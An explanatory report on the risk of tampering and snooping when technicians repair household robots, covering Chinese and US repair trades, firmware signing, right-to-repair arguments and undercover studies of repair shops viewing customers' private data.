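# Tampering risks when technicians service household and personal robots

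## How home robots are serviced and what tampering means

A home robot is a robot that moves or acts in a private home. The term covers robotic vacuum cleaners and lawnmowers as well as the four-legged and humanoid machines that manufacturers have recently begun selling to households. They all eventually wear out or break, and most need software updates. Whoever does that work can often reach the robot's cameras, memory and motors as well as the part that failed. Service access means any access to a robot's hardware, software or accounts that someone receives for installation, repair, maintenance, remote support or updates.

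Technicians' access to home robots creates an opportunity for tampering, which is a deliberate change to the robot that its owner did not agree to. Letting fewer people do repairs might help, but making changes visible to the owner afterwards might help more. The right choice depends largely on who does the repairs and which parts of the robot they work on.

### Who repairs home robots in 2026

China's robot repair trade is growing because more robots are being sold. Chinese factories built more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, according to *ECプラットフォーム、「ロボット修理救急車」を試験導入 1分で対応・2時間で駆け付け* (人民網日本語版, 2026), a report from the Japanese edition of People's Daily Online, but qualified repairers remain scarce. Unitree, a Hangzhou company, makes four-legged and humanoid robots. Until recently, customers who bought one through the retailer JD.com had to ship it back to Hangzhou when it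 failed. JD.com has since worked with manufacturers to train local engineers, who fix small faults at the customer's home. Repair centres in eight regions with high robot sales handle software faults and part replacements, according to *买一台机器人，维保再无后顾之忧* (张, 2026), an article in the newspaper Science and Technology Daily. JD.com expected its team to grow from a few dozen people to 100 within the year.

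These engineers are presumably authorised technicians, meaning repairers whom the manufacturer employs or approves. But a retailer pays them, and the manufacturer may never meet most of them. Manufacturers could become even more distant from the people who repair their robots. The People's Daily report describes a Chinese e-commerce platform that is testing "robot repair ambulances" and promises to answer within a minute, arrive within two hours and fix minor faults the same day. The platform wants to create more than 100,000 robot service jobs in five years, largely by retraining couriers and warehouse staff. Nobody has settled who will certify these workers or whether manufacturers will license outside repairers. A Japanese company has also developed a repair "ambulance" for humanoids (James, 2026, *Japanese company develops a humanoid robot 'ambulance' for on-the-spot repairs*).

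Independent technicians, who have no approval from the manufacturer, are moving into robot repair from the appliance trade. *当一位30岁家电维修师傅，开始修人形机器人* (2026), a profile in the Chinese business daily 每日经济新闻, describes Xie Jing, a 30-year-old technician who had specialised in robot vacuums since 2021. Xie bought a Unitree robot dog in 2024 to take apart and study, did a first paid robot-dog repair in 2025, and by October 2026 had repaired more than ten robot dogs and two humanoids. Xie often finds the dogs easier to repair than the vacuums, which pack dozens of sensors and several motors into a small case. A robot dog usually fails in a joint, the battery or the remote control, and the repairer can replace that part whole.

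Independents like Xie mostly get robots that are out of warranty or whose owners found the manufacturer's price too high. Many manufacturers do not give independents their software and calibration tools. Private homes are a small part of this business. Xie's robot-dog and humanoid customers are mainly hobbyists, children's coding schools, firms that rent robots out for shows, and university laboratories, and most repair orders are still for wheeled cleaning and delivery robots in commercial buildings. There is therefore little evidence about humanoid repair in ordinary households.

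Owners of smaller robots often ship them away for repair. Under HOOKII's *After Sales Service Policy*, owners of its robot lawnmowers arrange shipping to a service centre or the factory, and the company repairs or replaces the mower if the warranty covers the fault.

NEO, a humanoid robot for household chores from the American company 1X, costs $20,000 or $499 a month. 1X's own service team will offer maintenance and diagnostics in the home, according to Jungco (2025) in *1X NEO Humanoid Robot Promises Help With Household Chores*. The company's product page, *NEO*, rates the drives that move the robot's limbs for two million load cycles, or 100,000 at three times the normal load, and lists a one-day service replacement beside both figures. So the company expects to replace drives routinely.

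It is unclear whether any paying customer has a NEO yet. At the launch in October 2025, Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025) promised in *NEO Home Robot* that the first deliveries to homes would come in 2026. OODA Loop's news brief *1X NEO* gives the end of 2026 as the target for the first private customers in the United States. On 3 November 2026, Koetsier (2026) still called the robot "upcoming" in *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub*. Contrary Research's investor profile *1X* says the company is already starting "initial consumer deployments", but the profile is undated, so Koetsier's report is the safer guide. Even if a few robots have reached customers, 1X's service arrangements are almost entirely plans, and nobody can judge yet how they work in practice.

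1X's legal documents are no clearer. Its *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) restrict the robot to personal, domestic use and leave the warranty to later documents, including Terms of Sale that the customer receives at purchase. They contain no clause about who may service NEO or about the remote operators who will sometimes guide it. 1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025) covers names, payments, cookies and job applications, but does not mention the robot's cameras or video from inside a home. Public information about the operators comes from the product page and the press. According to Ynetnews' *NEO*, the first buyers must agree that employees wearing virtual-reality headsets can look through the robot's cameras and control it. Owners set the hours in an app, and 1X has promised to blur the faces of people who do not want to appear. Another news report, *1X's NEO Home Robot Launches*, adds that the owner must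 consent each time an operator connects. The pre-order documents do not make these assurances binding, though the Terms of Sale may.

### Firmware, root access and signatures

What a repairer can change depends partly on how a robot's software is organized. Firmware is the built-in software that starts a device and runs its hardware. A robot usually has several pieces of firmware, because the main computer, the battery and each joint may have their own small processors. An operating system, much like a phone's, sits above the firmware, runs the robot's programs and stores its files.

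Many newer robots also contain learned control models, which are large files of numbers, produced by training, that turn camera images and instructions into movements. Engineers can't read these files to see what they do, as they can with ordinary program code, so a changed model is hard to recognise by inspection.

Root access is full control over the operating system. A person who has it can read any file the system can read, install or remove programs, and switch off most software protections. Some repairs require root access, but many do not. A well-designed service tool would let a technician test a motor without giving them access to the owner's recordings.

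Manufacturers limit changes mainly by signing the robot's firmware. They use a secret key to compute a short code, called a cryptographic signature, from the software and attach it. The robot checks the signature with a matching public key, which cannot be used to make new signatures. Even a slight change to the software after signing makes the check fail, and the robot rejects the software. Secure boot repeats this check at every start-up, so software without a valid signature never runs.

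A signature shows who approved the software and that nobody has altered it since. It does not guarantee that the software is harmless, and it does not protect anything outside the signed files, such as settings, accounts or a camera that someone has replaced. Whoever holds the secret key has the final say over which software is approved, and that is normally the manufacturer, even after the customer has paid for the robot.

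### Four kinds of service access

Repairers and manufacturers get access to a home robot by visiting the home, taking the robot to a workshop, connecting to it remotely, or sending it new software. The table shows what each kind of access typically allows, though this varies a great deal between designs.

| | Home visit | Workshop repair | Remote support | Software update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Stored data** (maps, recordings, logs) | What the robot shows once the owner unlocks it | Everything in storage, unless encryption protects it | Logs, and whatever else the support tool opens | Can change what the robot keeps and sends |
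| **Accounts** | What the owner opens on the spot | Any account still signed in | Often works through the owner's account | Usually none |
| **Firmware** | With a service tool | Yes, and with more time | On some robots | Yes, often the whole purpose |
| **Learned control models** | Rarely | By reloading software | Recordings may help train later versions | Yes |
| **Sensors** | Cleaning, testing, simple swaps | Full physical access | Live pictures and sound during a session | Can change when and what they record |
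| **Motors** | Testing, simple swaps | Full physical access | Can move the robot during a session | Can change speed and force limits |

The number of robots at risk depends on how they are serviced. A dishonest technician on a home visit can harm only one household at a time, and someone else may be in the room. A workshop handles dozens of robots out of their owners' sight. A faulty or malicious update could reach every robot of a model within days, without a technician going near any of them.

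NEO's remote operators belong under remote support, even though they fold laundry rather than make repairs, because they receive live pictures and control the robot's body, which is more access than most repair jobs require. According to Jungco, 1X also intends to use data from household tasks to improve the robot's underlying AI, so one session can affect later software for everyone. 1X advertises that owners can pilot NEO "from anywhere in the world" with the app and a headset. On such a robot, someone who gets into the owner's account may be able to control its arms and legs.

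### A joint motor, from booking to return

If a motor in the front leg of a household robot dog begins to slip, the owner first has to book a repair, which means sharing an address, a description of the machine and perhaps a log file or a video of the fault. The owner has to trust the booking desk with the information that there is an expensive robot with cameras at that address, and trust that the person who arrives is the one the company sent.

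The visiting engineer decides that the joint needs replacing, which few owners can check. Under JD.com's arrangement, regional centres replace parts, so the robot has to leave the house. Ideally the owner would first sign out of every account and erase the maps and recordings. But a robot that will not start properly may not allow this, and a workshop may want the account left active so that it can test the repair. The owner then relies on the courier and everyone else who handles the crate not to tamper with the robot.

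At the workshop, a technician opens the robot's body. 张 watched a JD.com engineer, Jin Lei, tighten the leg screws on a robot about 1.2 metres long. Its front armour was off, leaving the mainboard and power board visible. A leg repair can therefore put the main computer within the technician's reach, and the owner has to trust the technician to work only on the leg.

The replacement joint is a module that typically combines a motor, gears, a position sensor and a control board with its own firmware. The owner trusts the supply chain to deliver a part that is genuine, is new if it is billed as new, and has unaltered firmware. Fitting the joint takes some skill. Jin explained that similar-looking screws belong in different places, and that a robot with a misplaced part can look perfectly assembled and still fail to stand.

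The technician then calibrates the joint so that the position recorded in the software matches its real position. 每日经济新闻 reported that Xie once replaced a joint module in a four-legged robot without finishing this step. When the power came on, the limbs thrashed and broke the gears, and Xie had to cut off the battery by hand. The report doesn't link the accident to manufacturers' closed calibration tools, but a repairer without the right tool is more likely to leave calibration unfinished, so withholding tools creates its own safety risk.

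The workshop may also install newer software so that the robot recognises the new module. The owner then has to trust both the manufacturer who wrote the software and the technician who loaded it. When the robot comes home, the owner connects it to the Wi-Fi, signs in and watches it walk across the room. This tests the motor reasonably well but reveals almost nothing about the rest of the machine.

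The old part may also stay behind at the workshop. A worn joint motor holds little of interest, but a head or a mainboard holds more. Parts that a manufacturer rejects can evidently keep working for a long time. Koetsier describes a NEO head that 1X had written off as a "factory defect" and that now responds to speech and picks films on the television. The robot's head contains cameras, microphones and an internet connection.

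### What counts as tampering

That repair could go wrong in several ways, each needing a different remedy. Tampering is a deliberate change to a robot's parts, software, settings or accounts that its owner did not agree to. For example, a technician tampers with a robot by fitting a used module and billing for a new one, or by secretly leaving a second login on it.

Snooping is looking at or copying data without permission and without changing the device. A technician who scrolls through a robot's recordings of a bedroom is snooping. This may well be worse for the family than a second-hand motor, but it doesn't alter the robot, so someone who inspected its parts and software afterwards would find nothing wrong.

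Careless work, as with Xie's thrashing robot dog, changes the robot without any intention to deceive. It differs from sabotage only in intent, which an owner who finds a badly calibrated joint usually can't establish. Records of what the repairer did would help with both carelessness and sabotage.

An owner who installs different software, fits a third-party battery or disconnects a microphone is modifying the robot. This is by definition not tampering, because the owner agreed to it. A robot cannot easily distinguish the two, so a lock that stops a dishonest technician from loading unapproved software will normally stop the owner as well.

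The definition depends on the owner's agreement, which makes some cases awkward. A customer who rents NEO by the month and must eventually return it is probably not the owner in law, so 1X could alter the robot even if the family objected, and this would not count as tampering. The same problem affects other occupants, meaning anyone who lives with a robot whether or not they own it. A lodger has good reason to object if the owner sets the robot to record the hallway, but this is not tampering under the definition. Automatic updates are even harder to classify, because most owners agree to them once, in general terms, without knowing what any later update will do. That agreement covers an update that fixes a fault, but it is debatable whether it covers one that removes a function the owner paid for.

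Designers can address tampering in two broad ways, and a robot can use both. Tamper-resistance makes unwanted changes hard to carry out, for example through secure boot or a locked case. Tamper-evidence makes changes visible afterwards, as a broken seal on a food jar does, but does not necessarily prevent them. Tamper-resistance requires no effort from the owner, though someone has to decide who is allowed to bypass it. Tamper-evidence can leave the owner free to make changes, but it helps only if someone checks it and knows what an honest repair should have changed.

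### Why a robot differs from a laptop

Repair shops have handled computers full of private files for decades. A laptop probably holds more of its owner's secrets than a robot vacuum does, but a robot carries its sensors from room to room, often while nobody is watching, and records everyone in the household. Kathleen McGee, a technology lawyer and former New York state official quoted in TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers*, described the data as ranging from where people keep their dish soap to live video of the home and its layout.

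A robot can also hurt someone. NEO weighs about 30 kilograms and can lift more than twice that, according to Jang and colleagues. 1X covers the body in soft polymer and uses drives that move gently. The shell stays soft whatever software the robot runs, but a software change can remove limits on speed and force that exist only in software.

Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Sale* (2020) warned buyers that its four-legged robot was not for use in homes or near children. At the 2026 World Robot Conference in China, visitors could order four-legged robots from a shopping street for delivery to their homes. The market has clearly moved toward home use, although those robots came from other companies and don't reflect a change in Boston Dynamics' position.

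In *Comprehensive Guide to Home Robot Security*, Hashemi and Hung (2025) write that robots are harder to keep safe in homes than in factories because homes are less predictable. They add that home robots have more capable moving parts than other smart-home devices, and that limited battery and computing power restrict the protections a robot can run. Their review of work from 2014 to 2024 found research on home robot security "limited and fragmented".

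The problem is older than that literature. *A Spotlight on Security and Privacy Risks with Future Household Robots* (Denning, Matuszek and colleagues, 2009) examined three robots on sale to the public in 2008. The Rovio was a mobile webcam for adults, the Spykee a toy "spy" robot with a camera, and the RoboSapien V2 a toy humanoid that could grip small objects. An outsider who could reach the Rovio over a network could watch and listen through it without a password, even when the owner had set one. Weaknesses in the Spykee could also let a stranger watch a child in a bedroom.

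The RoboSapien, a humanoid robot, looked harmless on its own because it could not transmit pictures and was too weak to open a door. Denning and colleagues then had it hold up a set of keys while another robot, the Rovio, filmed them. They judged the picture clear enough for somebody to copy the keys, though they did not make a copy. The experiment used clumsy toys in a laboratory, so it is weak evidence of how often such things happen. It does show that a safety check on one robot can miss what the robot makes possible in a house with other devices.

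Much of the paper concerns harms that data theft cannot cause. A robot could trip an older person who did not hear it coming, or frighten a child who had grown attached to it. Denning and colleagues also pointed out that a home has no trained administrator to look after its machines, and that guests, small children and people with disabilities live with choices someone else made about the robot.

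The attackers in the paper's scenarios are mostly strangers and neighbours who get in over a network. But one of its design questions for manufacturers bears directly on servicing: whether "software, hardware, or firmware upgrades" could disable security features or introduce malicious behaviour. The researchers did not test this, and they did not install an update from the Rovio's manufacturer that apparently added stronger Wi-Fi encryption.

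## Three views on who should be allowed to service a home robot

People who agree that servicing a robot creates risks still disagree about who should do it. Some would leave the work to the manufacturer and the technicians it approves. Others would let owners repair their own robots or hire anyone they like. A compromise is to allow any competent repairer who agrees to identify themselves, work with limited access and keep a record of the work.

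So far, people have argued about who should be allowed to repair products mainly in the context of phones, cars and kitchen appliances. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) gathered many of the arguments around a July 2019 workshop and assessed them in *Nixing the Fix*, a 2021 report to Congress. The inquiry predates the sale of humanoids to households, so some of its findings may not apply to a machine that moves around the house by itself.

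### Manufacturer control

Manufacturers first point to how much a service tool can do. CompTIA, a technology trade association, told the FTC that many remote diagnostic tools give access to the entire device, including its software and the owner's files. Microsoft added that outside repairers could compromise the hardware that protects a user's data and checks the device as it starts up. The Association of Home Appliance Manufacturers (AHAM) argued that servicing a connected appliance can mean working on its chips, firmware and security keys, where an honest mistake can leave it as vulnerable to hackers as sabotage would.

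AHAM is probably the trade group closest to household robots. Its manager of government relations told Minnesota legislators that some of its members make floor-care appliances, which presumably include robot vacuums (Keane, 2023). AHAM opposed the state's repair bill.

The argument about tools is stronger for a robot than for a washing machine, because a robot's service tools may let a technician move its limbs and remove its software limits on force. Manufacturers would rather give such tools only to people they have trained and can hold to a contract.

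Bad repairs can also hurt people long after the repair. The battery industry's trade association pointed the FTC to an Australian investigation of a mobile phone that overheated on an aircraft in 2011. A misplaced screw had punctured the battery, and the investigators thought an unauthorised repairer had probably left it there. Robots carry much bigger batteries than phones, and a robot can do damage without catching fire. Xie Jing's half-calibrated robot dog thrashed until its gears broke, and a manufacturer could fairly say that nobody should calibrate a robot without the manufacturer's training and tools.

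AI agents have strengthened this worry by making reverse engineering possible for people with little training. Reverse engineering means working out how a finished product operates without its blueprints, and agents can now do much of that work. *Cheap Reverse Engineering and What It Will Do* (Mandel, Choksi and colleagues, 2026) describes the owner of a solar inverter who had Anthropic's Claude work out how to control it. The resulting tool could change the inverter's real power output, and it came with a warning that nobody had reviewed the code. Mandel and colleagues write that agents have made devices easier to modify "without lowering the bar to evaluating them safely". Someone who asks an agent to make a robot walk faster could easily overlook the effect on its stopping distance.

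Manufacturers also say they know whom they are sending into a customer's home. AHAM told the FTC that manufacturers require background checks and drug screening for technicians in their networks, and generally keep track of repairs. Dyson and LG argued this more bluntly in letters to legislators, which Vice's *Appliance Companies Are Lobbying Against Right to Repair* summarised as suggesting that independent repairers might enter a home and then harm or hack the customer.

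AHAM's evidence for this was poor. It sent Vice two articles. In one, a woman trying to call a real repair company rang a wrong number, and strangers swindled her out of $420. In the other, a competent repairer fixed a washing machine that someone else had botched. But it would be enough for manufacturers to show that a company can trace a technician who misbehaves and stop giving them work, and that a customer who hires a stranger often can't. They don't need to show that independents are worse people.

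Manufacturers also worry about being blamed for other people's repairs. The Consumer Technology Association, which represents electronics companies, complained to the FTC about damaged reputations and the cost of defending lawsuits. Several trade groups added that journalists first reporting on a failed device seldom ask who last repaired it. Responsibility is even harder to sort out for a humanoid. According to CLM, an American association for insurance-claims professionals, the parties who might be liable include the hardware manufacturer, the developer of the AI model, the company that assembled the system and an owner who gave an ambiguous order. An outside repairer would be another. A manufacturer that can't tell what the repairer changed will struggle to defend itself, even if the robot had no defects when it left the factory.

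Manufacturers also control components through parts pairing, which uses software to tie a part to one device so that a replacement works fully only with the manufacturer's approval. Rosborough (2025) explains in *Source Code*, a report for a group of consumer organisations, that the device compares the part's identifier with the expected one and may disable functions if they differ.

John Perry, Apple's principal secure repair architect, defended parts pairing at an Oregon legislative hearing in 2024. He said a ban would force manufacturers to accept "parts of unknown origin", 404 Media reported in *Apple Is Lobbying Against Right to Repair Again*. Perry also told legislators that Apple supported the "vast majority" of the bill, according to Salem Reporter's *Legislature edges toward passage of ‘right to repair’ bill*. Google supported the bill despite its ban on pairing, so phone makers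 disagree about how dangerous an unapproved part is.

Apple's argument for pairing parts is stronger for robots than for phones. An altered joint could make a leg move dangerously, and a replacement camera will see inside someone's bedroom. But pairing also rejects genuine second-hand joints, so repairers suspect that safety is not the only motive.

### Open repair

Supporters of open repair reply that insecure devices are mostly insecure when they leave the factory. Paul Roberts, who founded Secure Repairs, a group of security professionals who campaign for repair rights, wrote in its *Statement on Ruling Upholding Massachusetts Auto Right to Repair Law* that "Repair is not a cyber risk." He blames poor software and companies with little incentive to put security ahead of new features. One of the group's examples is a flaw in Subaru's connected-car service, since fixed, that let a researcher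 reach location and driver data for millions of cars with little more than a number plate, without a mechanic's help or a service tool.

Roberts's slogan is overstated. The Subaru case shows that bad software can expose many more people than a bad mechanic can, but a dishonest technician with root access to a robot is still dangerous.

The group's argument about secrecy is stronger. Withholding manuals and diagnostic software protects a robot only if outsiders can't work out the same information themselves, and doing so is quickly getting easier. Mandel and colleagues cite a benchmark that tests how well AI models can reverse-engineer unfamiliar programs. GPT-5.5 fully solved 4% of the tasks. Four months later, GPT-6 Astra solved 56.9%, at about $13.50 per program. According to *Cybersecurity AI* (2026), consumer robots are still built on the assumption that an attacker needs rare expertise,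 which AI tools can now supply. If attackers can get the information anyway, secrecy mainly hinders honest repairers.

This is a good argument against secrecy, but not against every lock. Tom Verbeure, a hardware engineer whom Mandel and colleagues quote, used an AI agent to unlock features on an old signal generator in about an hour, and concluded that protections without secure boot and strong authentication are now "fundamentally broken". Well-made signature checks should protect a robot much better, and they work even if everyone has read the manual. But they also keep out the owner, so supporters of open repair need to explain why owners should be able to get past them.

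Their reason is that people who buy a machine should be able to inspect it and keep it working. Marie Gluesenkamp Perez, a member of Congress who used to run a car repair shop, told a House committee that Americans feel they are becoming "permanent renters", according to her office's *Rep. Gluesenkamp Perez Discusses Right to Repair* (2025). *I, Robot* (2026), a newsletter from the technology consultancy mkdev, applies the same idea to humanoids, arguing that nearly all of them are black boxes with locked firmware and paired parts, and that a home robot ought to last a decade or more. The newsletter offers no survey to support "nearly all", and Xie's success with Unitree's machines suggests that some robots are fairly open to outside repair.

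Manufacturers can also disappear. The shutdowns of Jibo, Cozmo and Moxie, three small social robots, stranded owners, according to *Co-Creating Buildable and Open Social Robot Study Companions with University Students* (2026). Spare parts don't help much if a robot depends on a server that the company has switched off. Weber closed the servers for its June smart ovens in September 2026, and Mandel and colleagues explain that a substitute server won't work because the oven accepts only June's security key. Volunteers have found a workaround, but it requires each owner to open the oven.

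Outsiders also find faults that manufacturers have missed or kept quiet about. In *Robot Teardown* (2021), Mayoral-Vilches, Glera-Picón and colleagues took apart three industrial robots, two arms from Universal Robots and a wheeled robot from Mobile Industrial Robots. They argue that repair and security research are much the same, because both require finding out what the parts are and how they connect. Over two years, their teardowns helped them report 100 security flaws, with 17 new entries in the public CVE catalogue of vulnerabilities. They also accuse robot manufacturers of organising distributors into "private networks" and supplying repair parts only to certified companies, and they call for a right to repair in robotics.

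The most striking safety finding by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues is that the older robot arm ran its safety logic on a chip whose data sheet labeled it unsuitable for safety-critical systems. They took this as proof that a closed repair network doesn't guarantee quality, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Chip makers often print such disclaimers, the same data sheet listed motor control among the chip's uses, and the safety of a robot arm depends on its whole design. The teardown does show that an outsider could notice the chip and question its use. The newer arm used a type of chip common in safety systems, though the researchers do not say why the company changed it.

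Most of the team worked for Alias Robotics, a robot security company with a commercial interest in the subject. They gained full control of the hardware by getting around the manufacturer's restrictions, but acknowledged that this was a threat to security as well as to the manufacturer's business. In *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025), the lead researcher, Mayoral-Vilches, still complains that robot vendors take too little responsibility for security and leave the burden to users.

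The FTC's report is the strongest support for open repair because it found "scant evidence" for manufacturers' justifications for restricting it. On safety, manufacturers had documented only one incident, the overheated phone, and supplied no data showing that independents who enter homes are more dangerous than authorised technicians. On cybersecurity, the FTC found no empirical evidence that independent shops were more or less likely to misuse customers' data. When asked, Walter Alcorn of the Consumer Technology Association did not know of any study on whether authorised repairs were better or more secure.

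Campaigners sometimes read too much into this. In *Fighting for the Right to Repair*, an article in Communications of the ACM, the Australian law professor Leanne Wiseman says there is "no evidence" that independent or home repairs create greater risk. The FTC found much the same, but a lack of evidence does not show that the risks are equal. The commission received only 22 responses to its call for empirical research, and most contained opinions rather than data. Manufacturers had a strong incentive to submit good evidence if they had it, so their failure to do so weakens their case. This matters less for robots, because hardly anyone was repairing household humanoids in 2019.

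The FTC also thought that independents could work as safely as authorised repairers if they had suitable parts, information and training. Many people find car repair a convincing precedent. Chris Pearson, a Vermont state senator, told the workshop that society lets any garage work on a ton of steel and should treat washing machines the same way. But garages have built up their knowledge over generations, and qualified robot repairers are scarce even in China.

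Finally, manufacturers profit from repair restrictions. A trade group for independent servicers of medical equipment told the FTC that some of its members charged $150 to $250 an hour for work that manufacturers reportedly billed at $500 to $600. No submission rebutted the claim that restrictions raise prices. This profit motive makes manufacturers poor judges of how much restriction safety requires, but it doesn't prove that the safety arguments are insincere, since a restriction can be both profitable and sensible.

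### Licensed and recorded access

The compromise has fewer campaigners, and some of its best advocates belong to the other camps. Craig Smith, a vehicle security expert and member of Secure Repairs, testified in a Massachusetts case about car data that independent shops and owners can get the power to send commands to a car's components "in a way that preserves security". Smith was defending open repair but accepted the manufacturers' point that this power needs safeguards.

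*‘Right to repair’ is coming to cars* (Hong, 2026) gives an industry view from Louay Abdelkader, a product director at QNX, which makes software for vehicles. He wants a "fine balance" between what owners can do with a car and the integrity of the car and its data. The FTC suggested something similar: manufacturers could give independent repairers the same parts and tools as their authorised ones, and would then have more confidence in repairs outside their own networks.

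AHAM's figures suggest that manufacturer control and licensing differ less than the rhetoric implies. In a survey of its members, more than 87% of some 20,000 repairers were local independent businesses that manufacturers had authorised. AHAM offered this as proof that any shop that meets the requirements can be authorised. Appliance manufacturers therefore already let outside businesses do most of their repairs, in effect under licence, and the dispute is largely over who sets the terms of the licence and who can refuse one.

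Suppose the robot dog with the slipping leg motor came under such a scheme. The technician would sign in to the service tool under their own name, and the owner would approve a job limited to that leg. The tool would let the technician move the joint, calibrate it and install its signed firmware, but not open the robot's recordings or add an account. The technician's access would end when the job did. The robot would keep a list of what the technician had done, and the owner would get a copy.

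This is hypothetical, but it would answer several complaints. Independents would get the calibration tool that many of them now lack. An honest repairer or manufacturer could show that a repair didn't cause a later fault. AHAM already praises its members' repair records for helping with insurance claims and criminal investigations, and records covering all repairers would be just as useful.

Limiting which files technicians can open would probably do more good than recording which ones they opened, at least against snooping. A record does little for a family whose bedroom videos are already on someone's phone, so it is better if the service tool never opens those videos.

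Legislators have drawn a similar line between ordinary repair and security. The Oregon bill that Apple opposed would not have required manufacturers to make a part that disables and resets a security lock, according to Salem Reporter. This line is hard to draw on a robot because even replacing a leg motor can involve security. If the new motor needs new firmware, the technician has to get past a security check to finish the job.

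A recorded session also doesn't cover everything that happens on the workbench. The service tool can log that a technician calibrated a joint, but it won't necessarily detect that they also opened the head and fitted a different microphone. Technicians can share logins, and thieves can steal them. A licence mainly deters people who think someone will read the record and can revoke their licence.

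Cost is a more immediate problem. GE sells a service tool for its appliances that reads logs, calibrates components and installs firmware. Only professional technicians can subscribe, and in 2025 GE advertised the subscription at $600 a year plus $199 for an adapter. Rosborough regards this as gatekeeping, because it shuts out owners and anyone who repairs only occasionally. A robot technician who worked on five brands at GE's prices would pay $3,000 a year plus nearly $1,000 for adapters, which is a lot for someone who repairs as few robots as Xie. Fees at that level would leave the work to large firms, and owners in small towns would again have to ship their robots away.

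Somebody also has to issue the licences. If manufacturers do it, they can refuse competitors and cite security as the reason. An independent body would be fairer, but it would need money, examiners and a way to make manufacturers honour its decisions. The car trade already runs licensing schemes for security-related work, but it can spread the cost over far more vehicles and repairers than the home robot trade can.

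It isn't obvious where owners fit in. A licence based on professional competence would bar people from changing a wheel on their own robot vacuum, which seems absurd. Mandel and colleagues mention a compromise that ties the right to reverse-engineer a device to owning it, though they don't endorse it over the other options. A repair scheme could similarly require proof of ownership from owners and proof of competence from anyone else. That would serve most owners well, but not lodgers or families who rent their robot.

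### Where the views part

The case for manufacturer control depends heavily on the belief that authorised technicians misbehave less than others. The FTC found no evidence either way. If authorised technicians snoop just as often, manufacturer approval gives customers someone to complain to but not much protection beforehand. Evidence that they misbehave much less would seriously weaken the case for open repair, but it would strengthen the case for licensing only if an independent licence improved technicians' behaviour as much as manufacturer approval does.

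Whether to restrict who may service a robot depends partly on where its serious flaws are, because even honest technicians cannot make it safe if strangers can break in from outside. If the flaws lie mostly in software and internet services, limiting who may open the case does little good and may do harm, since owners will put off repairs. The Auto Care Association (2026), which represents independent car repair businesses, told Congress that locking repairers out of vehicle data can itself compromise safety. Manufacturers have a better argument for restricting service if most of the serious attacks need a service tool or an open case.

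Unlike supporters of the other two views, supporters of licensing need to show that a scheme can check applicants properly, withdraw licences quickly and still charge fees that a small shop can afford. A scheme that is affordable but fails at checking and withdrawal differs little from open repair, except that it adds paperwork.

The most important disagreement may be about detecting tampering. If owners could reliably see what had changed after a repair, they could hire almost anyone, and there would be much less reason to restrict repair. But learned control models are hard to inspect, and a swapped camera may look identical to the original. Manufacturers can reasonably say that, until checks improve, it is safer to control who does the work. Open-repair supporters can answer that owners and researchers will never develop such checks for machines they aren't allowed to open.

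Someone has to keep the record of repairs. Manufacturers are best placed to store it securely, but they may need it to defend themselves in court, and they have reason to leave out their own remote sessions and updates. Owners have a stronger claim because the robot is theirs, but an owner who secretly sets it to watch a partner or lodger could also delete the entry that shows this. Supporters of recorded access have said much less about who should keep the record than about who should get the tools.

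Manufacturers no longer get to make some of these choices. Rosborough describes how several US states and the European Union already require companies to provide repair software for certain products, although mkdev points out that no repair law yet mentions humanoids by name. Morgan Lewis' *Navigating the Right to Repair Landscape in 2026* (2026), a law firm's guide for businesses, advises that security and safety reasons for restricting repair must be legitimate, documented and narrowly tailored. By that standard, a robot manufacturer might be able to justify locking the firmware that limits a leg's force, but it would struggle to justify locking the battery cover.

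## Whether authorised technicians abuse access less than independent ones

Nobody has measured whether authorised technicians abuse their access less often than independent ones. The closest evidence comes from undercover tests of Canadian computer and phone repair shops, in which technicians at both large chains and small local businesses snooped. The tests were too small to show which kind of shop is safer. There is better evidence that approval does not stop determined abuse. In one of the best-documented cases of a technician tampering with equipment in people's homes, the technician worked for the company that installed it.

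### What technicians did with rigged laptops

Ceci, Stegman and Khan (2022) ran the most thorough test, at the University of Guelph in Ontario, and reported it in *No Privacy in the Electronics Repair Industry*. They first asked 11 repair providers to replace a laptop battery. The job doesn't require a login, because a technician can check the battery before the operating system starts. All but one provider asked for the password anyway. The three national chains refused to take the laptop without it, while two regional and two local providers agreed to do the job but would not vouch for the result.

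None of the 11 repair businesses that Ceci and colleagues studied displayed a privacy notice, and none described a real safeguard when asked how they prevented snooping. One local technician called it "an honour system". Three of the five local shops wrote the customer's password on a sticky note and stuck it to the laptop, and two regional chains printed it on a label with the customer's name and phone number. Manufacturers weren't noticeably more careful. The researchers read the mail-in repair instructions of five laptop makers, and all five makers asked for the owner's login details. One warned that leaving them out could delay or prevent the repair, although owners could remove the password instead.

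For the main test, the researchers disabled the sound on new laptops, a simple fault that a technician can fix without opening the owner's files. They filled the laptops with documents, browsing history, a cryptocurrency wallet and revealing photographs, which they had permission to use. Half the laptops seemed to belong to men and half to women. Hidden software recorded what the technicians did. The researchers left laptops at 16 shops, which belonged to only 12 companies because the test included two branches of each chain.

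Technicians snooped in six cases. Five opened the revealing photographs, and the sixth looked only at the browsing history. Two copied photographs to an external drive, and one also took a file of passwords. Three cleared the list of recently opened files, and a fourth had viewed the pictures in a way that kept them off the list. Four of the six laptops appeared to belong to women.

| Type of provider | Laptops left | Usable logs | Technician snooped | Technician copied data |
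|---|---|---|---|---|
| National | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Regional | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Local | 8 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| **All** | **16** | **12** | **6** | **2** |

Ceci and colleagues report snooping in 6 out of 16 repairs, or 38%. But they had usable logs for only 12 repairs, and the rate among those was 50%. In two of the other four, the technician fixed the laptop while the experimenter waited, and so had little chance to snoop. The researchers could not recover the logs from the last two, both at local shops. One of those shops said it had installed antivirus software and run a disk clean-up to remove "multiple viruses", although the laptop was new and had none. If technicians snooped in both of those repairs, the total would be eight.

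With so few repairs, the true rate could be much higher or lower. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true rates that fit the data, is 25% to 75% for 6 out of 12 and 18% to 61% for 6 out of 16.

A later test by the Canadian television programme Marketplace produced a similar figure. According to MobileSyrup's *Repair techs at Best Buy, Mobile Klinik, and more* (2023), the programme left phones and laptops at 20 stores in Ontario. At four stores, the device showed no activity or was never switched on. Technicians at nine of the other 16 looked at private data, and one copied photographs to a USB drive. The nine included small shops as well as Best Buy and Mobile Klinik, a chain owned by the telephone company Telus. MobileSyrup doesn't break down the 20 stores by size, so readers can't tell from its report whether chains did better.

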